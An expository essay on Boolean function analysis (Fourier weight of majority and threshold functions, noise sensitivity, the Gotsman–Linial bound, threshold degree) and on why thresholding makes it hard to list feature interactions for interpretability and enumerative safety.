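# How thresholding turns low-degree scores into high-degree decisions

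## Scores, decisions and how interactions are counted

Thresholding turns a number into a choice. A spam filter adds up points for suspicious words and blocks a message when the total passes a cutoff. A language model, which writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, computes a number for every possible next token and, in the simplest setting, picks the token with the largest. The number is called a *score* and the choice is called a *decision*. A score with a very simple form can produce a decision with a complicated one. The analysis of Boolean functions, which studies functions whose inputs take only two values, makes this precise, and a vote among three people is enough to show the effect. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) uses that vote as a running example in its opening chapter.

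### A vote among three people

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the three votes, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. The score is the sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$. The decision is the sign of the score, which is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With three voters, the score is never zero.

Suppose the third voter switches from no to yes. The score goes up by 2, whatever the other two people did. For the decision it matters a great deal what they did. If they agree with each other, the third vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, the third vote settles the outcome. So the effect of one input on the decision depends on the values of the other two, and no sum of three separate effects can reproduce that. An *interaction* of order $k$ is a term in which $k$ inputs act jointly in this way. The score has none. The decision, as a polynomial in the votes, is

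$$\text{sign}(x_1+x_2+x_3)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

For a unanimous yes, half the sum of the votes is 3/2 and their product is 1, so the formula gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. For two yes votes and a no, half the sum is 1/2 and the product is −1, so it gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The other inputs follow by reordering the voters or flipping every sign. The unanimous vote has a *margin* of 3, meaning that the score is 3 away from the cutoff, and the split vote has a margin of 1, but the decision is the same in both. Half the sum is too big in the first case and too small in the second, and the three-way product term corrects both to 1. Thresholding discards the size of the margin, and a polynomial needs this interaction term to do the same.

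O'Donnell shows that every function of $n$ inputs valued +1 or −1, not only a voting rule, equals exactly one polynomial of this kind, a sum of coefficients times products of distinct inputs. (Squares never appear, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1.) This polynomial is the function's *Fourier expansion*. To construct it, take the product of the factors $(1+a_ix_i)/2$ for each input pattern $a$, which equals 1 at that pattern and 0 at every other. Then multiply each product by the function's value at its pattern and add the results. The polynomial is unique because the $2^n$ products of distinct inputs span the space of all functions on the $2^n$ patterns, which has dimension $2^n$, so the products are linearly independent.

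A quicker way to find the coefficient on a given product is to multiply the function by that product and average over all $2^n$ inputs. For a decision valued +1 or −1, this average is the fraction of inputs on which the decision agrees with the product, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Any one voter is on the winning side in six of the eight possible votes, so the coefficient on each single vote is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The product of all three votes matches the outcome only in the two unanimous cases, so its coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The product of any two votes matches the outcome in four cases, so its coefficient is zero and the formula above has no pairwise terms.

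Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)*, and O'Donnell both define the *degree* as the number of inputs in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient in the expansion. In the three-person vote, the score has degree 1 and the decision has degree 3. The *weight at level $k$* is the sum of the squared coefficients on all products of exactly $k$ inputs. The decision has weight 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 at level 1 and 1/4 at level 3.

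Those weights add up to 1, and they have to. Parseval's identity states that the squared coefficients of any function $f$ on these inputs sum to the average of its square:

$$\sum_S \hat f(S)^2 = \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of inputs, $\hat f(S)$ is the coefficient on the product of the inputs in $S$, and the average treats all $2^n$ inputs as equally likely. The square of a +1/−1 decision is always 1, so its weights always sum to 1 and one can read them as shares. The identity covers scores too, only with a different total. The sum of three votes has squares of 9 on two inputs and 1 on six, an average of 3, which matches its three coefficients of 1. All of that weight is at level 1.

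When a decision is yes exactly half the time, as in the three-person vote, the weight at level $k$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from interactions of order $k$. So a quarter of the variance in the three-person vote comes from the three-way interaction, and no choice of separate effects for the three voters can capture it.

### What depends on the bookkeeping

Some of these numbers depend on conventions, and it is easy to lose track of which. Suppose yes and no are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, for the votes (now $y_1,y_2,y_3$) and for the outcome. Then the same majority rule becomes

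$$y_1y_2+y_1y_3+y_2y_3-2\,y_1y_2y_3 .$$

Now there are three pairwise terms and no individual ones, although the voting rule has not changed. A claim that a system "has pairwise interactions" can therefore partly reflect the coding. The degree does not depend on the coding, because changing the coding replaces each input by a multiple of itself plus a constant. This can create or cancel smaller products but cannot remove the largest, so the degree is 3 in both codings.

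Weight also depends on how likely each input is. The average in Parseval's identity gives every combination of inputs equal probability, as if each voter independently tossed a fair coin. O'Donnell lists this uniform distribution among the hallmarks of a problem that suits these methods. The variables that people find inside language models don't behave like fair coins, because most of them are absent from most text and many occur together. The figure of one quarter for a three-way vote is correct for voters who toss fair coins, but it would have to be recalculated for other distributions.

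### Whether interactions exist, and how much weight they hold

Showing that a decision has high-order interactions does not show that they matter a lot for it. The two claims need different evidence.

Any +1/−1 decision that depends on at least two inputs contains an interaction. To see why, suppose a decision has none, so that its expansion is a constant plus a separate effect for each input. Flipping one input then always changes the output by twice the size of that input's coefficient. A +1/−1 output can only stay the same or change by 2, so each of these coefficients must be 0, 1 or −1. By Parseval's identity, the squares of all the coefficients sum to 1, so at most one input has a nonzero coefficient. The decision is therefore either constant or equal to a single input, possibly with its sign reversed.

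How much weight the interactions hold is another matter, and it can be very little. Take ten inputs and a rule that outputs yes only if all ten are yes. This too is a threshold on a score without interactions: add up the ten votes, subtract 9, and take the sign. The rule's expansion is

$$2\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1+x_i}{2}-1 ,$$

built on the same kind of product that Filmus uses for the event that a group of inputs all equal 1. Multiplied out, it has 1,023 terms besides the constant, one for every non-empty subset of the ten inputs, including 45 pairs, 120 triples and the product of all ten. Every one of them has the coefficient 1/512. So the rule has interactions of every possible order, and its degree is as high as a function of ten inputs can have. Yet all 1,023 terms together hold a weight of 1,023/262,144, about 0.4%. The constant accounts for the rest.

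The three-person vote is the opposite case, with a single interaction that holds a quarter of the weight. The calculation is longer for votes among thousands of people, but the aim is still to find how much of the weight lies at high levels.

Low-weight terms cannot always be ignored. Dropping all 1,023 terms from the ten-input rule leaves, in effect, a rule that always outputs no, which is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs. If the remaining input is the combination that unlocks a door, the approximation is accurate on average but useless for security. Weight is an average over inputs, which suits some people who want to list interactions, but others care about a single bad case.

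### Why the degree matters to anyone making a list

The expansion of a function of $n$ inputs can have up to $2^n$ terms, and the function's degree limits how many of them can be non-zero. A degree-1 function has at most $n+1$ non-zero terms, which are a constant and one term per input. With 1,000 inputs, that is at most 1,001 coefficients, which a person could read in an afternoon.

With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 possible triples. Checking the triples at one per second would take a little over five years. A million inputs have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take nearly 16,000 years to check at the same rate. With no limit on the degree, 1,000 inputs allow $2^{1000}$ terms, a number with 302 digits, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

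These counts cover all possible interactions, but far fewer may actually be present, and a sensible search would not check the possibilities in order. Still, a claim that a list of interactions is complete needs some argument about the terms nobody checked, and the counts measure how much that argument has to cover.

The people who have most wanted lists of this kind work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking apart its internal computation. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the field as a bottom-up approach that starts from parameters, which are the numbers that training sets; *features*, which are variables that can be present or absent and that stand for something such as a dog's snout or a word in French; and the circuits through which features act on one another. The space of a network's possible internal states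 grows exponentially with its size, and Olah argues that the only hope of understanding it is to break it into features that one can reason about independently. Where features interact, reasoning about them independently gives the wrong answer.

A network's features are not labelled, and it can store more of them than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron therefore often responds to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much wider network that learns to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a few active units at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the problem of finding a dictionary, a set of directions such that every internal state is a combination of a few of them. The researcher picks the size of the dictionary in advance, and *Feature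 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this size is distinct from the number of features the network has, which is unknown. So the $n$ in all the counts above is uncertain for a real model, and Olah writes of millions or billions of features.

### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious use for a complete list of a model's features is *enumerative safety*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defines this as using the list to explain the model's computations in terms a human can understand, and so guaranteeing that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. The paper calls this an ambitious dream and describes sparse autoencoders as a hoped-for step toward it.

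Olah's note gives the motivation. For safety, one would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Such a claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training, while machine learning mostly deals in averages over a known range of inputs. Testing can't settle the claim because there are always more inputs, but a model has a finite number of parts. Olah suggests that if researchers solved superposition and could also scale their methods to large models, a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", and with it some understanding of everything the model can do. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and according to the essay there is a significant chance that the whole research direction won't work.

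The note refers readers to a longer version of the argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, which appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. That paper adds an important qualification. A full list of features makes it easy to say that the model lacks a particular feature, such as one for deceptive behavior. But a model that represents the world well will represent deception too, just as an honest person knows what a lie is. The more useful claim would be that the features for deceptive behavior take no part in certain circuits. Establishing that requires knowing how features interact, which even a complete list of them does not show.

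That second kind of knowledge has turned out to be hard to get for a whole model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections between features that result from the features' overlap in storage and don't help the computation. They now see these interference weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behavior on one example to reasoning about the model in general.

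Some researchers have also become less enthusiastic about complete accounts. Nanda (2025), in the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from full reverse-engineering to narrower problems with measurable results. The team's accompanying essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, judges near-complete reverse-engineering to be "far out of reach", partly because learned dictionaries still reproduce a network's activity with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. The team also gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after poor results on several practical test tasks, because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify the field's effort. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, defends full understanding as a goal worth a big bet, but concedes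 that the strictest measures of success give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. One reader objected in the comments that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The same requirement applies to any method meant to provide guarantees.

Even when the features are known, anyone listing their interactions must choose between those of the score and those of the decision. For three voters, the score's list has three entries, one for each vote, and together with the cutoff it determines every outcome. The decision's list has a fourth entry, in which all three votes interact. With a thousand features, the score's list and the cutoff can take 1,001 numbers, while the decision's list can be too long for anyone to write down. But the worry about a model that lies concerns what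 it does, which is a decision, and that is a reason to list the decision's interactions.

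## Majority: how much high-degree weight a threshold creates

In a majority vote among three people, the decision has one interaction, which holds a quarter of its weight. With more voters, the score is still a plain sum with no interactions, but the decision has more of them, and their share of the weight rises toward a limit. Below, we calculate that limit and show how the answer changes when voters have unequal weights or the score itself contains interactions. Throughout, votes are independent fair coin flips, and the number of voters $n$ is odd to avoid ties.

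### The exact coefficients

Majority treats all voters alike, so the coefficient on a product of votes depends only on how many votes are in it. If that number is even, the coefficient is zero, because reversing every vote reverses the outcome but leaves the product unchanged. Each vote pattern in which the product matches the outcome is therefore paired with a reversed pattern in which it doesn't, and the two cancel.

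For the odd levels, O'Donnell uses the fact that one person's vote matters only when the others tie. The outcome equals $x_n$ times a tie indicator (1 if the other $n-1$ votes split evenly, 0 otherwise), plus a part that doesn't involve $x_n$. The coefficient on any product containing $x_n$ is therefore the probability of a tie times the average, over tied patterns, of the product's other votes multiplied together.

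With five voters, one vote changes the majority only when the other four tie. This happens in 6 of their 16 patterns, so each single vote has the coefficient 6/16 = 3/8. For a three-way product, the coefficient is 3/8 times the average product of two of the other four votes over those ties. Two voters agree in 2 of the 6 ties and disagree in 4, so their product averages −1/3 and the coefficient is −1/3 × 3/8 = −1/8. The five-way product uses all four other votes, and every tie has exactly two noes, so their product is always 1 and the coefficient is 3/8. Squaring the coefficients and adding them at each level gives weights of 5 × 9/64 = 0.703 at level 1, 10 × 1/64 = 0.156 at level 3 and 9/64 = 0.141 at level 5.

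O'Donnell's general formula, for a set $S$ of $k$ votes with $k$ odd, is

$$\widehat{\text{Maj}_n}(S)=(-1)^{\frac{k-1}{2}}\;\frac{\binom{(n-1)/2}{(k-1)/2}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}.$$

The last factor is the probability of a tie. When $k=n$, the fraction in front of it equals 1, so the coefficient of the product of all $n$ votes is the same size as that of a single vote. The decision therefore has degree $n$, the highest possible, for every odd $n$.

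| Level | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.123 | 0.106 |
| 5 | – | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| above 7 | – | – | 0.102 | 0.181 |

O'Donnell shows that the weight at each fixed level decreases as the number of voters grows and converges to a positive limit, given in the last column.

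### The limit for many voters

The limits come from a calculation that at first looks unrelated. Take a random vote $x$ and make a noisy copy $y$ by flipping each person's vote independently with probability $t$. Write $\rho=1-2t$, which is the correlation between a vote and its copy. Now average the product of the two outcomes, $f(x)f(y)$. Expand both as polynomials. Terms for different sets of voters average to zero, and a set of $k$ voters contributes its squared coefficient times $\rho^k$. So

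$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]=\sum_k \rho^k\,W_k ,$$

where $W_k$ is the weight at level $k$. Anyone who knows the left side as a function of $\rho$ can read the weights off its power series.

For many voters the central limit theorem supplies the left side. Divided by $\sqrt n$, the two scores behave like a pair of standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. One can build such a pair by drawing a point in the plane from a normal distribution that looks the same in every direction, and measuring it along two lines that meet at the angle $\theta=\arccos\rho$. The two measurements have opposite signs when the point lands in one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$. That happens with probability $2\theta/2\pi=\theta/\pi$. The outcomes therefore differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and

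$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]\;\to\;1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\rho+\frac{\rho^3}{6}+\frac{3\rho^5}{40}+\frac{5\rho^7}{112}+\cdots\right).$$

In the limit, level 1 has weight $2/\pi\approx 0.637$ and level 3 has a sixth of that. The table gives the weights at higher levels. Convergence of a function doesn't by itself prove that each coefficient converges at a useful rate. O'Donnell uses the exact formula to show that for $k<n/2$, the weight at an odd level $k$ exceeds its limit by a factor of at most $1+2k/n$. With 1,001 voters, the weights at the first seven levels are within 1.4% of their limits.

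So about 36% of the weight of a large majority vote is in interactions, and this share stops growing. But it is spread thinly over a great many levels. The weight at an odd level $k$ falls like $(2/\pi)^{3/2}k^{-3/2}$, and the total weight above level $k$ like

$$W_{>k}\approx\frac{(2/\pi)^{3/2}}{\sqrt k}\approx\frac{0.508}{\sqrt k}.$$

This is a very slow decline. Getting the remainder down to 10% means including interactions up to about order 26, and getting it down to 1% means going up to about order 2,600, because cutting the remainder by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many levels. (The second figure needs millions of voters for the approximation to apply. O'Donnell states it for $n\ge 2k^2$.)

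The number of terms is a bigger obstacle to listing them all than the number of levels. With 1,001 votes, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ products of exactly 25 votes. In majority, all of those products have the same coefficient, so a single number describes the level. A weighted vote with a thousand different weights lacks this symmetry.

### Close votes are the cause

Majority's high-degree weight comes from close votes. The decision changes abruptly at the cutoff, and for inputs near it, flipping any one of many coordinates can change the outcome.

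The *influence* of a voter is the probability that switching that one vote changes the outcome. The *total influence* is the sum over voters, which equals the average number of people who could each have changed the result alone. It also equals $\sum_k k\,W_k$, the average order of the terms, each counted in proportion to its weight. With five voters, each has influence 3/8, so the total is 15/8, which matches 1 × 45/64 + 3 × 10/64 + 5 × 9/64.

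For large $n$ the total influence of majority, which is the expected number of pivotal voters, is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. With 1,001 voters this is about 25. In about 95% of elections the margin is 3 or more and nobody is pivotal. In the other 5% the margin is 1 and all 501 voters on the winning side are pivotal. Total influence is also the average order of a term, weighted by squared coefficient, so these close elections raise that average to 25 even though 64% of the weight is at order 1.

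*Noise sensitivity* measures the same thing with several votes changing at once. It is the probability that the decision changes when each input flips independently with probability $t$, and for a large majority the wedge calculation has already produced it:

$$\text{NS}_t=\frac{\arccos(1-2t)}{\pi}\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt t\quad\text{for small }t.$$

If 1% of votes flip, the majority outcome changes 6.4% of the time, whereas a decision that copied a single voter would change only 1% of the time. If 0.1% flip, the majority outcome changes 2% of the time. The probability of a change scales roughly as the square root of the fraction flipped. Flipping a fraction $t$ of $n$ votes moves the sum by about $2\sqrt{tn}$, while the sum is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, so the outcome is at risk when the margin is below roughly $\sqrt t$ times its typical size.

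Noise sensitivity also limits the weight at high levels for any decision, so a decision that rarely changes under a little noise can't have much weight in high-order interactions. Noise at rate $t$ multiplies the contribution of a level-$k$ term to $\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]$ by $(1-2t)^k$, which is at most $e^{-2}$ once $k\ge 1/t$. The weight at levels $1/t$ and above is therefore at most $2/(1-e^{-2})\approx 2.31$ times $\text{NS}_t$.

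### Votes with unequal weights

Majority weights every input equally. A *linear threshold function* generalizes it to the sign of any weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When the constant is zero and no single weight is large compared with the rest, the central limit theorem applies as before and the spectrum is close to majority's. Arbitrary weights are harder to analyze because the sum may be far from normally distributed.

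Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (1999), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, first proved a noise bound that holds for every choice of weights, of order $t^{1/4}$. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, improved this to order $\sqrt t$, with a constant that tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ as $t\to0$. The constant for majority is $2/\pi\approx0.64$, so Peres's bound is within 26% of the true value.

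O'Donnell's version of the proof needs no central limit theorem. Let $t=1/m$. Assign each input independently at random to one of $m$ groups, then pick one group at random and flip everything in it. Each input flips with probability $1/m$, independently of the others, which is the noise in question. Now fix the grouping and the starting pattern, and treat each group as one voter who flips either all its members or none. The result is a weighted vote among $m$ voters. In any weighted vote, switching a given input can only push the outcome one way, so the input's influence equals the absolute value of its degree-1 Fourier coefficient. The squares of these $m$ coefficients sum to at most 1, so their absolute values sum to at most $\sqrt m$. Flipping one of the $m$ groups at random therefore changes the outcome with probability at most $\sqrt m/m=\sqrt t$.

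Together with the factor of 2.31, this means that no linear threshold function has more than $2.31/\sqrt k$ of its weight at levels $k$ and above. For majority the figure is $0.508/\sqrt k$, so giving the inputs unequal weights increases the tail by at most a constant factor.

#### Is majority the worst case?

It would be neat if they couldn't even do that. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that majority is the least noise-stable linear threshold function on any odd number of inputs, at every noise level. This is false. Jain (2017), in *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, gives a five-person example in which two of the voters have two votes each:

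$$\text{sign}(2x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5).$$

The heavy voters have influence 1/2 and the others 1/4, so the weight at level 1 is 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16 = 0.6875, against 0.703 for the ordinary five-person majority. Jain's note credits Gopi, in 2013, and Heilman and Kane with independently noticing that the conjecture fails. Biswas and Sarkar (2022), in *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, show that it holds for one and three voters and fails for every odd number from five up. According to *When Majority Fails* (2026), Gopi also showed that for any fixed number of voters the conjecture holds when the noise is close enough to zero.

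The counterexample's 0.6875 is below the value for the five-person majority but still above the large-$n$ limit of 0.637. O'Donnell suggests a replacement conjecture, that every linear threshold function is at least as stable as the limit $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$. A related conjecture, also from Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, is that every linear threshold function has at least $2/\pi$ of its weight at levels 0 and 1 (the constant and the separate effects).

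A bound of 1/2 has a short proof. Let $\ell$ be the score and $f$ its sign, so that $|\ell|=f\ell$. The score has only constant and single-input terms, so the average of $f\ell$ involves only those coefficients of $f$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}|\ell|=\mathbb{E}[f\ell]\le\sqrt{W_{\le1}}\;\|\ell\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\ell\|_2$ is the root mean square of the score. Khintchine's inequality, a classical result about random signed sums, states that $\mathbb{E}|\ell|$ is at least $\|\ell\|_2/\sqrt2$. Hence $W_{\le1}\ge1/2$.

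Khintchine's inequality is tight only for a score with two equal weights and nothing else. That score ties half the time, and if ties count as yes, the decision is "at least one yes", which has 3/4 of its weight at levels 0 and 1, well above the 1/2 that the inequality guarantees. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants*, used this gap to prove that the true minimum is strictly above 1/2. Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*, treat scores with two heavy weights separately and reach 0.551, a figure they credit to GPT-6's refinement of their earlier argument. The conjectured minimum of 0.637 is still unproven. Interactions therefore hold at most 45% of the weight of any thresholded weighted sum, and probably at most 36%.

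There is also a result in the other direction, and I think it changes how one should read the 36%.

O'Donnell proves that any yes/no decision, threshold or not, has at most about $2/\pi$ of its weight at level 1 if no single input has a large coefficient. A balanced decision, one that comes out yes half the time, has all its remaining weight in interactions, so if it depends only slightly on each input, at least about 36% of its weight is there. Taking the sign of a sum is one way to reach that minimum.

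#### Dominant weights and high cutoffs

The way below 36% is to let one input dominate. If one weight exceeds the sum of all the others, the decision simply copies that input and has degree 1. In between, the change is gradual. Give one voter $a\sqrt n$ votes and everybody else one vote. The heavy voter's coefficient is the probability that the rest fail to outvote them, and each other voter's coefficient is the small probability of being pivotal. With the normal approximation, the weight at level 1 is

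$$\big(2\Phi(a)-1\big)^2+4\varphi(a)^2 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of falling below a given value. At $a=0$ this is $2/\pi$. It is 0.70 at $a=1$, 0.92 at $a=2$ and 0.995 at $a=3$. Among 1,001 voters, $a=2$ means a person with about 63 votes, and that is enough to cut the interactions from 36% of the weight to under 8%.

Moving the cutoff has the same effect on the total, because a constant in the score acts like a voter who never changes sides. Suppose a yes requires the sum to be at least two standard deviations above zero, which happens 2.3% of the time. The formula still applies, except that its first term now belongs to the constant. The constant then holds 91% of the weight, the separate effects 1.2% and the interactions 7.7%.

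But the constant doesn't show which inputs lead to a yes. Without it, interactions account for 87% of the variance in outcomes, far more than in a balanced vote. Interactions dominate in any rare decision. By O'Donnell's sharp form of the level-1 inequality, a decision coded 0 or 1 that comes out yes with probability $\alpha\le1/2$ has weight at most $2\alpha^2\ln(1/\alpha)$ at level 1, and its variance is about $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. If one input in a thousand leads to a yes, separate effects can account for at most about 1.4% of the variance, whatever the rule.

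### Scores that already contain interactions

A score may include products of inputs. The sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ is a *polynomial threshold function* of degree $d$, and one would expect it to be more sensitive than a weighted vote. Let $s$ be the sum of 1,001 votes and take the score $s(s-2)$, which expands into pairwise products, single votes and a constant. The score is negative only at $s=1$, so the decision is yes unless the yes side wins by exactly one vote. This happens about 2.5% of the time, and switching any one of the 1,001 votes then changes the decision. The total influence is about 50, twice that of majority.

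This decision also shows that a large total influence does not imply a large non-constant weight. Its non-constant terms together hold less than 10% of the weight, but their average order is over 500.

Gotsman and Linial conjectured, in work that O'Donnell dates to 1990, that examples of this type have the greatest total influence among signs of degree-$d$ polynomials. In the exact form of the conjecture, the maximum occurs when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and changes sign $d$ times, between the $d+1$ possible sums closest to zero. Each change of sign adds roughly one majority's worth of influence, so the maximum would be about $d\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ when $d$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$. The weaker form is only that total influence is at most a constant times $d\sqrt n$, and this is the form that matters for most uses. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial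 threshold functions* (2009) shows that it is equivalent to a noise sensitivity of at most a constant times $d\sqrt t$, the natural extension of Peres's theorem.

For degree 1 the exact form is true, and majority is the extreme case. For higher degrees there was no progress for almost twenty years, and the first bounds, around 2009, had an exponent of $n$ that crept up toward 1 as the degree grew. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, brought the exponent down to 1/2 for every fixed degree:

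$$\text{total influence}\;\le\;\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{O(d\log d)}\;2^{O(d^2\log d)} .$$

Kane splits the inputs into blocks and shows that, on a typical input, only about the square root of the number of blocks can affect the sign. In the other blocks, the polynomial's average is so large compared with its variation that the sign is almost certain. Kane then repeats the argument inside the blocks that can affect the sign. This method produces the two extra factors, which grow so quickly with $d$ that the bound is useless for all but very low degrees.

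The exact form of the conjecture is false. Chapman found counterexamples for many cases with $d\ge2$, published in 2018, and Kim, Maldonado and Wellens (2017), in *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2*, independently found a family of quadratic scores that exceeds the conjectured maximum for every odd $n\ge5$. These scores treat three of the inputs differently from the others. They exceed the conjectured maximum by a fraction of about $1/(8n)$, or roughly one part in 8,000 with 1,001 inputs, so the counterexamples refute the claim about which score is extreme but raise the maximum only slightly.

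The weak form now has a proof. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions* that OpenAI released a paper on 25 September 2026 showing that the total influence is at most $8d\sqrt n$. They use this bound to derive a noise sensitivity of at most $8d\sqrt t$. Grebennikov (2026) reports the same result in a 7 October update to *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*.

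Grebennikov's paper sets out and checks an argument that GPT-6 Pro found for the related problem of testing whether a degree-$d$ score differs from zero (for a sum of votes, whether the vote is tied). The argument treats multiplication by the decision as a large matrix whose entries are the decision's Fourier coefficients. Because the decision is a limit of ratios of two degree-$d$ polynomials, certain blocks of the matrix have low rank, which caps the sum of their squared entries. It follows that such tests have total influence at most about $2.5\,d\sqrt n$. Grebennikov notes that this does not appear strong enough to give the Gotsman–Linial bound for signs, and says OpenAI's proof uses roughly similar ideas with several additional ingredients.

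The constant 8 is about ten times what the symmetric examples need, which matters for modest $n$. A decision on 1,001 inputs has total influence at most 1,001, so the bound is nontrivial there only for degrees up to 3. The noise version is more useful because it does not depend on $n$. Combined with the earlier factor of 2.31, it puts at least 90% of the weight of any degree-$d$ sign below about level $34{,}000\,d^2$, however many inputs there are. This is very loose, since majority needs only 26 levels, but no guarantee of this kind had a clean dependence on $d$ until this autumn.

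A linear score's decision keeps at least 55% of its weight at levels 0 and 1, but polynomial scores have a much weaker guarantee. For a score of degree $d$, O'Donnell proves only that the decision keeps at least $e^{-2d}$ of its weight at levels up to $d$, and some decisions keep less than $2^{1-d}$. At degree 5, some decisions therefore have under 6.25% of their weight at levels 0 to 5, and all the rest is in interactions of higher order than any in the score.

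## Threshold degree: the simplest score that can produce a decision

Different scores can produce the same decision. The total $s$ of an odd number of votes and its cube $s^3$ always have the same sign, so both produce majority, although with three or more voters $s$ has degree 1 and $s^3$ has degree 3. Majority's own Fourier expansion, which has interactions of every odd order, also has the right sign, so it would serve as a score.

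Someone who sees only the outcomes therefore can't tell which score a system used, but can still ask how simple the score could have been. The *threshold degree* of a decision is the lowest degree of any polynomial that is nonzero on every input and whose sign always matches the decision. Majority has threshold degree 1. If a decision has threshold degree 7, every score that produces it contains a product of at least seven inputs. Like ordinary degree, threshold degree is the same whether yes and no are written as +1 and −1 or as 1 and 0.

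### Exact, approximate and sign-only

The ordinary degree of a decision is the degree of the one polynomial that equals it exactly. Its *approximate degree* is the least degree of a polynomial that comes within a fixed error, say 1/3, of the decision's value (+1 or −1) on every input. Approximate degree is at most the ordinary degree, and it is at least the threshold degree because a polynomial that close to the decision has the right sign.

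Sherstov and Wu (2019), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0*, note that replacing one constant error strictly between 0 and 1 with another changes the approximate degree by at most a constant factor. Threshold degree is the limit as the allowed error approaches 1. This is because dividing any score by its largest absolute value gives a result between −1 and 1 that has the right sign everywhere, so its distance from the decision is less than 1, though possibly only slightly.

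| Decision on $n$ inputs | Degree | Approximate degree | Threshold degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (yes if all are yes) | $n$ | order $\sqrt n$ | 1 |
| Majority ($n$ odd) | $n$ | order $n$ | 1 |
| Parity (product of all inputs) | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |

AND and majority have threshold degree 1 because each can be computed by comparing a sum to a cutoff, as in the ten-input rule and the three-person vote. A degree-0 score can't compute either one, since a constant has only one sign.

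Majority has the widest possible gap between the last two columns, up to a constant factor. The best approximation to its value by a multiple of the vote total uses the multiple $2/(n+1)$. A unanimous vote then gives $2n/(n+1)$, which is too high by $(n-1)/(n+1)$, and a one-vote margin gives $2/(n+1)$, which is too low by the same amount. With 1,001 voters the error is 0.998, although the sign is always right. Some weighted votes are much harder to approximate. Sherstov and Wu mention decisions of threshold degree 1 that need an approximating polynomial of degree proportional to $n$ even when the allowed error is exponentially close to 1.

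AND and majority differ in the middle column because their decisions change at different values of $k$, the number of yes inputs. Both functions treat all inputs alike, so averaging an approximating polynomial over every reordering of the inputs doesn't increase its error. Minsky and Papert showed that this average is a polynomial in $k$ alone, with a degree no higher than before. This polynomial has to jump from near −1 to near +1 between two neighboring values of $k$ and stay near ±1 at all the others.

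Now substitute $k=n(1+\cos\theta)/2$, which turns a polynomial of degree $d$ in $k$ into a sum of cosines up to $\cos d\theta$. By Bernstein's inequality, the slope of such a sum in $\theta$ is at most $d$ times its largest absolute value. Majority changes in the middle of the range, where a step of one in $k$ is a step of only about $2/n$ in $\theta$, so $d$ must be of order $n$. AND changes at the very end, between $k=n-1$ and $k=n$, where the same step is about $2/\sqrt n$ in $\theta$, and the slope then forces $d$ only up to order $\sqrt n$. (This sketch leaves out a real difficulty, which is that nothing constrains the polynomial between whole numbers, where it might be large.)

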